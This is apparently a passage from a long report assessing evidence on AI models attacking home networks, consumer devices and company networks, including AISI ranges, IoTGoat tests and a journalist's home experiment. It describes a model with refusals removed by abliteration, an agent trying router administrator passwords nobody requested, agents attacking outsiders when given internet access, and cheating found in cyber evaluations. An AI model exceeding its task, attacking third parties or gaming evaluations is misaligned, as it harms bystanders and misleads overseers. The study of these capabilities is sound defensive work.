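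Newer models may need less help. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 on eight scenarios from the Incalmo researchers' benchmark. It captured every flag in the four small and medium ones, using a modified version of a general hacking scaffold that had made no progress with Claude Sonnet 4 in the earlier study. The scaffold and some of the networks had also changed, so the newer model may not explain all of the improvement. But when Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested Opus 4.6 on a different network, working with a team of other agents gave it no verified advantage over working alone. A weak result from an old scaffold could therefore be due to the scaffold, the model or both, and the only way to find out is to change one and keep the other the same.

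### Why a score can be too high or too low

The designer of a range normally makes sure that at least one route leads to the goal, since an impossible test would be useless for comparing models. *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a page from the security firm SpecterOps, which designed and built ranges for AISI, advertises custom scenarios for specific attack paths. The probability that a route is open, *q* in the earlier formula, is 1 on such a range, but a well-kept home may have no open route. Range scores are therefore too high as estimates for homes, even if they measure a model's skill accurately.

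Most ranges also lack defenders, and AISI's don't penalise a model for setting off alerts. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested the effect of adding AI defenders to two simulated networks. Without the defenders, Opus 4.6 captured all 6 flags on the small network and 20 of 30 on the large one. With a defender on every machine, or one defender controlling all of them, it captured none.

These defenders had administrator access to the machines they protected. On the large network they made every server unreachable, which would have stopped a real business from working. A single defender on one machine did much less, and the attacker still captured 4 of 6 flags on the small network and 18 to 21 of 30 on the large one. Most of the researchers work for security companies, which have a commercial interest in automated defence. Leaving defenders out of a test distorts the results less for homes,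 which rarely have any.

Published solutions can also raise scores. In the same study, an agent appeared to capture 19 of the 27 flags in a commercial training network, but the researchers could verify only 14 after discovering that it had looked up published solutions. A realistic test should still let an agent look up a public exploit for a particular router, because a real attacker would do that too.

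Testing a model with its safeguards disabled overstates what ordinary customers could do with it, but leaving them on can hide the model's skill. Two of the agents Lin and colleagues tested, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the task and so found nothing, although the same underlying models worked without refusing when run through ARTEMIS. Singer and colleagues had to leave out some of OpenAI's models because safeguards stopped the models from carrying out attacks.

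Tight limits and technical faults lower scores. The DeepMind researchers allowed only 30 commands, which would barely cover a careful look around a small network. On the 27-flag training network, an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, captured at most one flag in eight of ten runs because dropped connections or frozen tools ended them early, whereas a criminal who lost a connection would reconnect.

### A test for ordinary homes

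A valid test of home networks needs a representative sample of homes. Researchers could ask several hundred households for permission to record their router models, firmware versions, settings and connected devices, then rebuild a random selection of these networks in a laboratory with the same equipment. People who volunteer probably look after their networks better than average, so the researchers would have to correct for this with sales figures and internet scans. They would not plant flaws or guarantee a way in, and a network that no model could enter would count as a failed attack.

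In the main round, every router would run its maker's current firmware, or the last version released if the maker no longer supports the router. A second round would use the versions the researchers found in people's homes. The difference between the two rounds would show how much of the risk comes from updates that nobody installed.

The model would start on the internet side of the router, knowing only the household's public IP address. The laboratory would need to imitate the internet, with an email service, a few websites and, if manufacturers agreed, copies of their cloud services. Without those copies, the test would miss the kind of weakness that exposed the DJI vacuums. Using the real internet would make the test more realistic, but AISI's agents attacked outsiders when they had access to it. The test would also leave out an attacker parked within Wi-Fi range. Irregular excludes such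 physical steps from its scoring because AI systems can't currently perform them.

Simulated residents would read email, answer questions, sometimes click links, close their laptops and restart the router when a film stops playing. The researchers could base click rates on field studies such as the one at Braunschweig. There is much less evidence on how families respond to an agent that keeps up a conversation, and Irregular admits that its simulations can't fully reproduce human behaviour. The researchers should therefore repeat the test with careless, average and cautious residents. They should also run it once with nobody at home, to separate the technical attack from the deception.

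Each level of compromise would have its own score and its own proof.

| Level of compromise | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|
| A list of devices | Name most of the devices that are really there, without inventing others |
| Control of one device | Fetch a secret image from the camera, or change a harmless setting on another device |
| Control of the router | Change a harmless setting that only an administrator can change |
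| Access to personal computers and accounts | Read a marked file on the laptop, or a marked message in the family's mailbox |
| Lasting control of the network | Fetch a new secret after the residents restart everything and change a password |

An average across these levels would hide the difference between a model that lists the devices in every house and one that reads the tax returns in a few. The testers would also report how success rises with the token budget and run the whole test both with and without safeguards.

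To deal with Irregular's objection, the testers could help a stuck model past one obstacle, let it continue, and count everything after that point as assisted. If a model usually failed at the router but reached the laptop easily once inside, its unassisted score would be low, even though anyone who already had a way past the router could use it to reach the laptop. A human expert and a simple script should also attack the same home networks, because a break-in that the script can manage too doesn't depend on a frontier model.

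The sample would have to be large. If a model got into 10 of 100 homes, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 18%. Even if it got into none, the true rate could be as high as 3%, or about 4 million homes in the United States.

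## What happened when models were tried on home networks and consumer devices?

By December 2026, nobody had published a test on a representative sample of homes. The public evidence comes from smaller tests on a journalist's house, a virtual router with deliberate flaws, phones in a laboratory, and gadgets on people's desks. In several of these tests, a model gained control of a device, but in most of them the model began with access that a stranger on the internet wouldn't have.

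### An agent in a journalist's house

In September 2026, Will Knight, who writes an AI newsletter for WIRED, spent a few days watching an agent attack his home network. The agent used a version of GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with its refusals removed by abliteration, which means finding and altering the patterns inside a model that lead to refusals. Knight accessed the altered model through the startup Abliteration AI and ran it in CyberStrike, a scaffold for security work.

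Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, the files needed to run it, by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai wanted the time to strengthen its controls, but a version that doesn't refuse requests was on sale by September. Knight thinks this version offers hacking abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Astra for the price of a pizza, though he didn't compare the models himself.

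The agent listed about a dozen devices and reported weaknesses in several. The printer let anyone on the network log in, which could expose tax returns waiting to print. The stereo revealed the last song it had played and let anyone on the network change the music. A number of smart devices needed firmware updates. Knight doesn't describe the agent using any of these weaknesses to take over a device.

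The agent got into one machine, a Linux computer. Its scans suggested that the computer was fairly secure, so Knight asked whether it could find a way to log in. It worked out a valid username from the names of other machines and tried some obvious passwords, which failed. It offered to write a program that would try many more, but Knight told it not to. The agent then found a cryptographic key, a file that can be used instead of a password, on the machine it was already running on. The key let it into the Linux computer, where it began searching for a password that would give it full control. Knight doesn't report that it found one.

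The agent found that key because it was running on Knight's own machine, which had permission to log in to the Linux computer, a personal computer that Knight also owned. An agent that had started on the internet, or had only broken into the printer, would probably have had no key to find.

That is still a realistic situation, because a parent who opens a malicious attachment gives an attacker much the same position. The experiment is therefore useful evidence about lateral movement. Few families keep login keys on their laptops, but the owner of a small office who also looks after its server might. The agent's behaviour is more impressive than the list of weaknesses it found, which an ordinary scanning program could have produced. After guessing had failed and Knight had ruled out more guessing, the agent found a different way in without a hint about where to look.

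A few hours later, Knight asked the agent to look for new machines on the Wi-Fi. It found the router and also tried several common administrator passwords, which he hadn't requested. None of them appears to have worked. Even this attempt required the agent to be inside the network.

A second home test shows why a person has to check an agent's list of devices. Melablog's *Ho chiesto all'Ai di configurare il Router, lo ha fatto* describes how Iván Linares used two agents to look for intruders on his Wi-Fi. Both flagged the same unfamiliar devices. Linares then switched off his devices one at a time to see which names disappeared, and found that two supposed intruders were a security camera and a sensor he had almost forgotten. The camera was supposed to connect only when the alarm was on.

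One of the agents, OpenAI's Codex, worked from a browser tab open on the router's settings page. It found that WPS, a feature that lets devices join the Wi-Fi with a button or a PIN, was still on, although Linares thought he had disabled it. With his approval, it changed the settings and restarted the router. This shows that an agent can administer a home router, but Codex didn't have to break in because Linares had given it control at the start.

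### Why 247 successes in 260 runs isn't a 95% success rate against homes

Swinea, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *VEXAIoT*, measured something that Knight's experiment couldn't, which is how reliably agents can repeat an attack. They used two agents, both running on ChatGPT 5.1 Thinking, an older model than the GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in the exploit tests described earlier. The agents worked in this order:

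1. A scanning program examined the target and listed the services it offered.
2. Another program looked up public exploits for the versions it found.
3. The planning agent chose a series of attacks and put them in order, so that an attack that needed a password came after one that could obtain it.
4. The attacking agent picked a tool for each attack, wrote the command and ran it.
5. The planning agent checked the result and, after a failure, asked for a different approach.

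The main target was IoTGoat, a virtual router deliberately built with common household-device flaws for teachers and researchers to study. The agents attempted ten attacks on it, 20 times each, and succeeded in 189 of 200 runs. They also tried three attacks on Metasploitable2, another training system with deliberate flaws, and succeeded in 58 of 60 runs. Overall, they succeeded in 247 of 260 runs, or 95%.

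These successes vary greatly in seriousness. In some, the agent could run its own commands on the router or opened a way to return later. In another, it crashed the service that looks up internet addresses. One attack counted as a success when it turned a page in the router's settings red, which proved that the agent's code had run in the browser. Another counted when the agent erased the router's logs.

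The 95% can't be applied to homes, because the researchers had already met most of the conditions for a real attack. The target was certain to have the flaws. The researchers started the agents inside the network, gave them the target's address, and described the target's software in the planning agent's instructions so that that agent would choose attacks that could work.

Six attacks also needed a password. The agents could get one by intercepting traffic while another virtual computer logged in to the router without encryption. In a real home, the attacker would have to be listening when somebody logged in to the router's settings page, which may not happen for months, and the login would have to be unencrypted. A different attack depended on the router installing an update.

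The model may also have seen the solutions in training, since IoTGoat is public and people have written about it for years. In one log, it cited "the IoTGoat challenge" to justify its choice of exploit, which matched the challenge's intended solution. A model can't rely on a memorized solution to break into an unfamiliar camera.

In terms of the earlier formula, a route was always open on these targets (*q* = 1), so running the same attack 20 times on the same virtual router gives an estimate only of *p*, the chance that one try works. Suppose that one home router in ten had flaws this serious, and that the attacker was already inside every home. The success rate would then be

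0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095

or 9.5%. The one in ten is invented, and for routers with current firmware the true share is probably much lower. For an attacker on the internet, the rate would fall further.

The result is still bad news for anyone who owns such a router. Of the 13 failures, seven happened because the model refused to help, five because it wrote faulty commands, and one because it made something up. An altered model like Knight's would probably have avoided the refusals, and if all seven had succeeded, the success rate would have been nearly 98%. The agents could complete all ten attacks on IoTGoat in under four minutes when they ran several at once, using fewer than 6,000 tokens. Swinea and colleagues didn't try a conventional script on the same targets, so their results don't show how much of this required a model.

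### Real phones with their defences on

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* avoids the weaknesses of training systems by testing models on real phones, databases and other software, with the normal defences on and no planted flaws. The testers set a starting position and a goal, such as reading the messages on a phone or keeping access after a restart, but don't tell the model how to reach it. In one challenge, the model starts in an ordinary app with no special permissions and has to steal a file from the phone's downloads folder. In another, it can only send the phone a text message. The model proves that an attack worked by producing a hidden value it could not otherwise have read.

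Because nobody planted a flaw, the testers don't know in advance whether a challenge has a solution. Irregular therefore predicts how difficult each one will be, then revises the estimate after seeing what the models achieve. It also looks for partial progress. For example, the testers install an app with an unusual name on a phone. A web browser shouldn't be able to detect which other apps are installed. If a model attacking through the browser mentions that name in its reasoning, the model has probably found a flaw, even if it never reaches the goal.

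Some models have completed whole attacks, and others have found usable flaws without completing one. On one phone, a model combined several flaws in a new way and reached private information. In the text-message challenge, a model tried to use the message to activate the phone's voice assistant, though Irregular doesn't report that this worked. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the manufacturers and has promised a fuller account.

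The successful phone attack is the best evidence from these tests that a model can get past the defences of a modern consumer device. Phones are a valuable target because families keep their email and photos on them. However, Irregular names no models, gives no success rates and doesn't say where the attack began. An attack that began with a text message would be much more alarming than one that began in an app on the phone, because the attacker would need only a phone number and wouldn't have to get somebody to install the app.

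The results are even less informative about the rest of a home. Irregular lists routers among the devices in its collection but describes no attack on one. It plans to add embedded devices (which would include cameras), their companion apps, and larger networks in which the model has to move from one machine to another.

### Devices that people attacked themselves

*Everything I own, owned*, a blog post by a security professional, covers equipment that the larger tests leave out. The author gave Claude Opus 5 the firmware and update programs for five devices: a webcam, a monitor, a microphone, a video-capture adapter and a Wi-Fi light. Over two weeks of evenings, the model worked for about 13 hours in total and the author typed 98 messages, some of which only told it to continue. The adapter took an hour and a half, much of it while the author slept.

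The webcam had almost no protection against altered firmware. Claude wrote a program that installed a modified version, which let the webcam record with its green light off. The microphone accepted commands that could turn its mute light on or off whether or not it was muted. Claude also found how to change the monitor's firmware, but the author hadn't installed the altered version for fear of breaking an expensive screen. That risk probably wouldn't stop an attacker, though a monitor that suddenly stopped working might make the family suspicious.

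These four devices were plugged into the computer that Claude was using, so it could practise on the exact devices and reach them by cable. This removed two of the largest obstacles from the earlier camera example. The author argues that malicious software on a family's computer could likewise experiment on whatever was plugged in. That seems right, but the attacker would already control the computer that holds the tax returns. Altering the webcam would also let the attacker watch the room and perhaps hide there after the family had cleaned the computer.

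The Wi-Fi light is more relevant to breaking into a network. It was the only one of the five that checked whether an update came from the manufacturer. Claude found a flaw that let any device on the same network turn off this check without a password, and the author used it to install altered firmware that changed the light's name. The work took 2.4 hours of the model's time and ten messages. With a little direction, a current commercial model got past a real defence and took control of a real household device. But the attack started inside the network, and the author didn't try to move from the light to a laptop.

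The author used Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary programming tool. Knight found that Claude Code and Codex would help with only a narrow range of security tasks, such as setting up a laptop's firewall. Claude may have helped the author more because the author asked it to document devices that were plainly on the desk and to build update tools for them. Much of that work is the same whether the person asking owns the webcam or wants to spy through someone else's, so a safeguard can't easily distinguish between the two cases.

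*Cybersecurity AI* (2026) describes similar work on three consumer robots, using an open-source scaffold called CAI. The agents found 38 vulnerabilities, which the paper estimates would once have taken specialists months to find. A robot window cleaner accepted Bluetooth commands without a login, though an attacker would have to be nearby to send them. The weaknesses in a robot lawnmower affected at least 267 connected machines, much as DJI's server flaw affected thousands of vacuums. Work on a powered exoskeleton, worn to assist walking, exposed more than 3,300 internal support emails. However, 38 is a count of flaws, and finding many flaws in one robot still gives an attacker control of only one device.

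In *Agent Smith Gets Hardware*, a July 2026 conference talk, Plogas promised a demonstration of agents attacking a cheap smart device to which they had physical access. The agents would attack it through its debug port, a connection on the circuit board that engineers use for testing, and intercept its traffic through a fake Wi-Fi access point. The announcement advertises "zero human intervention", which presumably means none after somebody had opened the device and connected the wires. Someone who buys the same device could use this method to look for flaws, but a stranger can't use it on a camera that is already on a family's wall.

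### A smart-home test without results yet

*ALIoTh* (Pironti, Arena and colleagues, November 2026) describes a planned test that comes closer to a whole smart home. The test network has a camera, a smart plug and a gateway that passes messages between devices. If an attack on one device fails, the planning agent can turn to another, and it can reuse a password that works on more than one. The researchers will measure success rates, token use, and how long the agents take to gain full control of each device.

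The paper was written before there were any results, and the test design leaves out much of the difficulty of a real break-in. All three devices have known flaws, and the attacker starts on the same network with a list of every device's make, model and software version. By contrast, the agents in Linares's home needed his help just to identify a camera.

### What the tests covered

| Test | Starting position | Realism of the target | Level of compromise | Human help |
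|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight's home | On the owner's computer, inside the network | A real home | A list of devices and access to a second personal computer | Knight chose tasks and forbade one method |
| Linares's home, in Melablog | Logged in to the router as its owner | A real home | Nothing beyond the access he gave | He checked devices by hand and approved changes |
| Swinea and colleagues | Inside the network, with the target's address | Virtual training systems with deliberate flaws | Control of a virtual router | Setup and a description of the target, then none |
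| Irregular | Varies, and unknown for the successful phone attack | Real phones with defences on, and no router results | Private information on a phone | A goal and a starting point, but no route |
| *Everything I own, owned*, four devices | Connected by cable | Real devices | Control of a webcam and a microphone, and ways to replace firmware on the others | Firmware files and 88 messages |
| *Everything I own, owned*, Wi-Fi light | Inside the network | A real device that checked its updates | Control of one device | Firmware files and ten messages |
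| *Cybersecurity AI* | Varies, with Bluetooth range for the window cleaner | Real consumer robots | Control of single devices, and flaws affecting a fleet | Little, according to the paper |
| Pironti and colleagues | Inside the network, with a list of devices | A small smart home with known flaws | No results yet | An operator can step in |

The tests on real devices show that models can find new flaws in them and sometimes take control. The IoTGoat test shows that agents can reliably exploit old flaws in a router once they can reach it. In Knight's experiment, an agent went from one computer in a home to another. But these results come from different models, targets and starting positions, so they can't be combined as evidence of one complete attack. For example, an agent that can take over a light from the same Wi-Fi may have no way to reach that Wi-Fi from the internet.

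No test published by December 2026 appears to have measured whether a model, starting from the internet and working without human help, could get past an unmodified home router with current firmware and ordinary settings and reach a personal computer behind it. There is also no published result for a shorter test in which the model only has to take control of the router. Anthropic's worm spread from device to device, but it started inside the network and the devices had no passwords.

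People have done something close to the longer version. In October 2025, Childs reported that two contestants had used eight bugs to get through a small-office router and into the storage device behind it. The skill to break into single devices was more common. At the same contest, one team broke into a phone, a camera, a smart-home hub and three storage products, according to TecnoAndroid's *Samsung Galaxy S26 violato due volte al Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026).

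So this route works against some equipment, at least for experts with time to prepare. Testers could put a model through the same contest. Irregular already has routers in its laboratory and can set the model's starting position, so it could probably test the first half of that attack before building the larger networks it has planned.

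## What have models done against whole company networks, simulated and real?

Testers have worked on company networks for longer than on home networks. Their company tests measure whether a model can keep an attack going through dozens of steps that depend on one another, which most of the home experiments did not. At the start of 2026, no model could finish the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) simulated attack on a weakly defended company. By December, two models were finishing a harder one, on a network where AISI had planted no way in.

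### Thirty-two steps

The Last Ones is AISI's simulated company network. A model starts with access to the network and needs 32 steps to take it over completely. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the oldest, GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 9.8. The best single run completed 22 steps, which AISI equated to roughly 6 of the 14 hours a human expert would need for the whole attack. By that estimate, the remaining ten steps would take the expert about 8 hours.

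The same study found that each tenfold increase in the token budget added about the same number of steps. Going from 10 million tokens to 100 million raised scores by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needs more money to get this improvement, but no extra skill. According to The Decoder, a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85.

Money alone would not have gone very far, though. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps, so its results roughly follow

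steps ≈ 9.8 + 6.2 × log₁₀(tokens ÷ 10 million)

If that relation held through step 32, an average run would need about 38 billion tokens to finish, which would cost about $32,000. Nobody has tested the relation that far, and it may well not hold. But a better model soon finished the attack within the original 100 million tokens.

That model was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 it became the first to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, matching the best run in the earlier study. AISI's estimate of the human effort is rough, at 20 hours in this evaluation and 14 in the earlier study.

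The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18 each. If every step had been equally hard, the failed runs would have stopped after about 12 on average. The hardest steps were therefore probably late in the attack, although some runs may have stopped there because they ran out of tokens.

In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

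Doubling the full-solve rate sounds like a large improvement, but the chain arithmetic shows how small a change could produce it. If the 32 steps were independent and equally reliable,

0.963³² ≈ 0.30 and 0.984³² ≈ 0.60

Average reliability per step would only have to rise from about 96.3% to 98.4%. Each step would then fail less than half as often, but the difference might barely show up in a test of single steps. The sample is also small. In ten attempts each, two models with the same true success rate, near 45%, would differ by three or more successes about one time in four. Completing Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement is real, but its exact size is uncertain.

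By the summer, The Last Ones was nearly too easy to be a useful test of the strongest models. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the simulation. The open model GLM-5.2, at about $46 a run, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which put it roughly seven months behind the leading closed systems. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a high score may not always reflect the skill a test was meant to measure.

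### A network with no planted route

AISI's next range, Zero Energy, was much harder. It represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*. AISI built it with SpecterOps, and the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Reviewers found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI did not expect any public model to solve it in 2026.

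The company ran its Windows computers through Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and machines. It had three separate installations, for corporate work, management and research, so an administrator of one did not automatically control the others. Administrators used a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, the network signed or encrypted its internal traffic, and the machines ran security software.

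Each model started on a separate computer connected to the network, with no account on the company's systems. It had to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems and prove it by recovering a scrambled form of the main administrator's password. AISI gave it this objective but no directions for achieving it.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run.

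| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur also reports, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the limit AISI had set for The Last Ones.

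Several news reports gave a much shorter time. The Jakarta Post, for example, wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* explains below its headline that this was the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median was 15.4 hours, which is a better guide to what an attacker could expect. Succeeding in all 12 runs also doesn't guarantee perfect reliability, because a model that succeeded 80% of the time would have about a 7% chance of doing so.

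How the models worked may matter more than their score. Help Net Security reports that they formed hypotheses about how the hardened services behaved, tested them, combined findings from different machines, and wrote or fixed tools as needed. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. On a range with a planted route, a model that keeps searching will eventually look in the right place, but on Zero Energy it had to work out for itself which approaches were hopeless and which needed another attempt. A model attacking an unfamiliar camera or router would face the same problem.

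GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones, a network with a planted route, but never solved Zero Energy, which had none. A high score on the first kind of network was therefore a poor predictor of performance on the second. Tests of single skills also did little to predict this difference. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra averaged 100% on network attack tasks and Sol averaged 94%. On finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, Astra scored 100% and Sol scored 85%.

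Irregular also concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. "Hardened" covers a wide range of protection, which may explain the apparent contradiction with AISI's result. Irregular's tests include real products with their normal defences on, while Zero Energy lacked some of those defences.

### What made Zero Energy easier

The condition that matters most for a home is AISI's mistake in setting up the range's router, which let a model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network. The model still had no login, but it could reach protected servers directly from its starting machine, without first breaking into the company's outer computers as AISI had intended. AISI says the models therefore began from "assumed compromise", in which the attacker already has a foothold.

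The models still had to defeat the internal defences, so the result isn't trivial despite the mistake, and real routers have configuration errors too. But a home's main protection against strangers is its outer barrier, and Zero Energy didn't properly test whether a model could get past one. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and test models starting both outside and inside the network.

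Several other conditions helped the models:

- AISI had switched off the developer's safeguards.
- The range had automated security software but no security team, and neither people nor AI systems responded to alerts.
- Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates login secrets from the rest of the computer, was off because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. Attackers often collect such secrets on one machine to get into the next, so its absence may have removed a real obstacle.
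- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and AISI ran the GPT-6.2 Astra tests between 10 and 13 November.
- The goal was narrow. The models had to recover one administrator's password hash (the scrambled form), and did not have to find and remove valuable research unnoticed.

The simulated company was also small, with no cloud services for managing accounts, no real users and no accumulated old systems. These differences could make a real company's network easier or harder to attack. Old systems give an attacker more weak points, and users can be deceived, but cloud services add monitoring and other problems that the models didn't have to solve.

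AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair as a description of the models' skill on this network, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results. But the findings don't set a minimum success rate against real companies, where a security team could stop an attack that succeeded every time on the range. Irregular's tests of evading detection give some reason to think a security team would make a difference. Astra scored 52% on them, practically the same as Sol's 51%.

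Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, writes in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models changes the risks for all organisations. He considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. But Infosecurity Magazine quotes him warning that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

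These statements are compatible. A company with weaker defences than Zero Energy and nobody monitoring its network could be an easy target, while one with a good security team might stop the same model within an hour. According to Diario TI, Haigh expects the attacks to be detectable. However, detection helps only if somebody reacts in time.

Haigh also predicts that open models will match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, because AISI's work suggests that they lag the frontier by four to six months. The timing is uncertain. AISI cautioned that its measurement of the lag did not predict whether open models would reproduce the more recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and the Astra models are a further jump.

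### Networks that nobody built for a test

Two cases from real networks cover some of what the ranges leave out. The first is the ARTEMIS test described earlier, which Lin and colleagues ran on Stanford's computer science networks and published in December 2025.

In the university test, ARTEMIS earned points for finding separate flaws, whereas in Zero Energy, Astra had to follow a single route to the end. Together, the tests show that models can search a large, untidy network and complete a long attack on a small, tidy one, but not that one model can do both on the same network. ARTEMIS also had the university's permission, which removed the risk that staff would shut it out.

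In the second case, the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, the OpenAI models had no such permission. The breach is the best public evidence that models can start outside a real company and get in without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI said that Astra, the model that later solved Zero Energy, "was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face". OpenAI had rated its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level for cyber risk, and it now rates both Astra models at Critical, the level above. A model can reach Critical by carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

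The breach is much weaker evidence about home networks. Hugging Face runs a public service where strangers upload and download files, so it has to accept connections that a home router would block. We also can't calculate a success rate from one breach, because nobody has counted the similar companies that models tried and failed to enter.

Criminals are using AI against companies too, though few details are available. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers used scaffolds to connect models to ordinary hacking tools, then searched internet-facing systems for weaknesses. Some attacks interrupted services or gave the attackers a foothold. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the weaknesses were not new and the tools did nothing an ordinary attacker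 couldn't do.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said at the end of November that AI tools appeared to have enabled an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The government has not identified the tools or how the attackers used them, so the case is weak evidence of what a model can do alone.

### What carries over to a five-person office

Of the abilities shown in these tests, persistence would carry over most directly to an office with a router, shared storage, five laptops, a booking computer and email hosted by a cloud company. An agent that can work for 15 hours, drop approaches that fail and build tools as it goes could do the same against the office's storage and printers. Zero Energy has no defenders, which seriously limits it as a model of a large company but is realistic for this office, which has nobody to respond to alerts.

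The foothold carries over less well. The probability of completing an attack from outside is

*f* × *s*

where *f* is the chance of getting a foothold and *s* is the chance of finishing from there. Suppose each of the five employees has a 2% chance of opening a malicious attachment that works. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.10

or 10%. If a model then finishes the attack 30% of the time, as Mythos Preview did on The Last Ones in April, it succeeds against 3% of such offices. If it always finishes, as the Astra models did on Zero Energy, it succeeds against 10%. Further improvement in *s* is then impossible, and only a better way in can raise the total. The 2% is invented, and an office is not The Last Ones, but the calculation shows why a perfect score from inside a network can still mean a low success rate from outside.

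A foothold in an office may also disappear. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted nearly two working days, and simulated machines stay on throughout. If someone takes the infected laptop home in the evening, the agent loses contact with the storage it was attacking. It could resume the next morning, or first take over a device that stays on, such as the storage or the router, but that adds a step that it may have to complete before the laptop closes.

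The Windows part of the tests is the least likely to carry over to small offices. In a company that uses Active Directory, whoever controls the main administrator account can control every Windows computer joined to the directory. Many small offices have no equivalent. Their laptops have separate local accounts or are joined to a cloud service, and breaking into one doesn't automatically give the attacker control of the others.

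The attacker would have to find something else that connects them. The owner may use the same administrator password on every machine, or may have left the storage password in a document. The attacker could also use the mailbox to get into other accounts, as described earlier. An agent good at following such leads might do well, but Zero Energy had no cloud accounts or real users, so it provides no direct evidence. By contrast, an office with its own Windows server and Active Directory resembles a very small version of the simulated company, probably without the dedicated administrator's workstation or the separate research installation. The test results apply most directly to an office like this, once an attacker is inside.

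Some of the NCSC's advice suits a small office better than the rest. Haigh wants organisations to patch exposed systems within hours and monitor them continuously. An office without IT staff can patch that quickly only where automatic updates exist, and will rarely monitor its systems continuously. It can remove internet access from services that don't need it, which is a single decision that requires no monitoring afterwards. Haigh also says to replace exposed systems that nobody can patch or monitor, and to assume until then that someone may already have compromised them. In a small office, such a system could be an old storage device that the owner opened to the internet years ago and forgot.

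### Easier to break, or less to break into?

If a model can defeat a hardened company network, an ordinary home network would probably be easier. Homes don't have three separate administrative systems or a dedicated workstation for the administrator, and many have a camera that nobody has updated since buying it. Nobody at home reads the alerts, so a model that is mediocre at hiding its activity would still go unnoticed.

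The argument for the opposite conclusion is that a home gives an attacker far fewer possible routes. A company has servers that staff and customers must reach, hundreds of accounts, and machines that have to trust one another for people to do their jobs. A home has perhaps 18 devices, few of them reachable from outside, and a laptop that may accept no connections from the camera.

In the university test, ARTEMIS found nine valid vulnerabilities on about 8,000 machines. At that rate, there would be roughly one vulnerability for every 50 homes with 18 devices each. The true figure is probably higher, since ARTEMIS can't have found everything and a university looks after its machines better than most families do. But a model that can find a weakness somewhere on a large network may still find none in a particular home.

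A simple calculation puts both arguments together. Suppose a company has 200 independent routes to what the attacker wants, and each has a 2% chance of being open. The chance that at least one is open is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

or 98%. A home with ten routes of the same quality would have at least one open only 18% of the time. To be as vulnerable as the company, each of its routes would need a 33% chance of being open, more than 16 times the company's figure. Some neglected homes may be that bad, while a well-kept one almost certainly isn't. Real routes are not independent, because one careless administrator can weaken many at once, so the numbers only illustrate how a small number of routes can offset poor maintenance.

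Which argument is stronger depends on where the attacker starts and what they want. If the attacker starts from the internet, an ordinary home is probably helped more by having less to reach than it is harmed by weak maintenance, as long as nothing has been opened to the outside. An attacker who is already inside and wants any device would usually find a home easier than Zero Energy, because an old camera or television box may take very little skill to break into. The laptop with the tax returns is a harder target because its maker patches it, it may trust nothing else on the network, and there may be no administrator account elsewhere that controls it.

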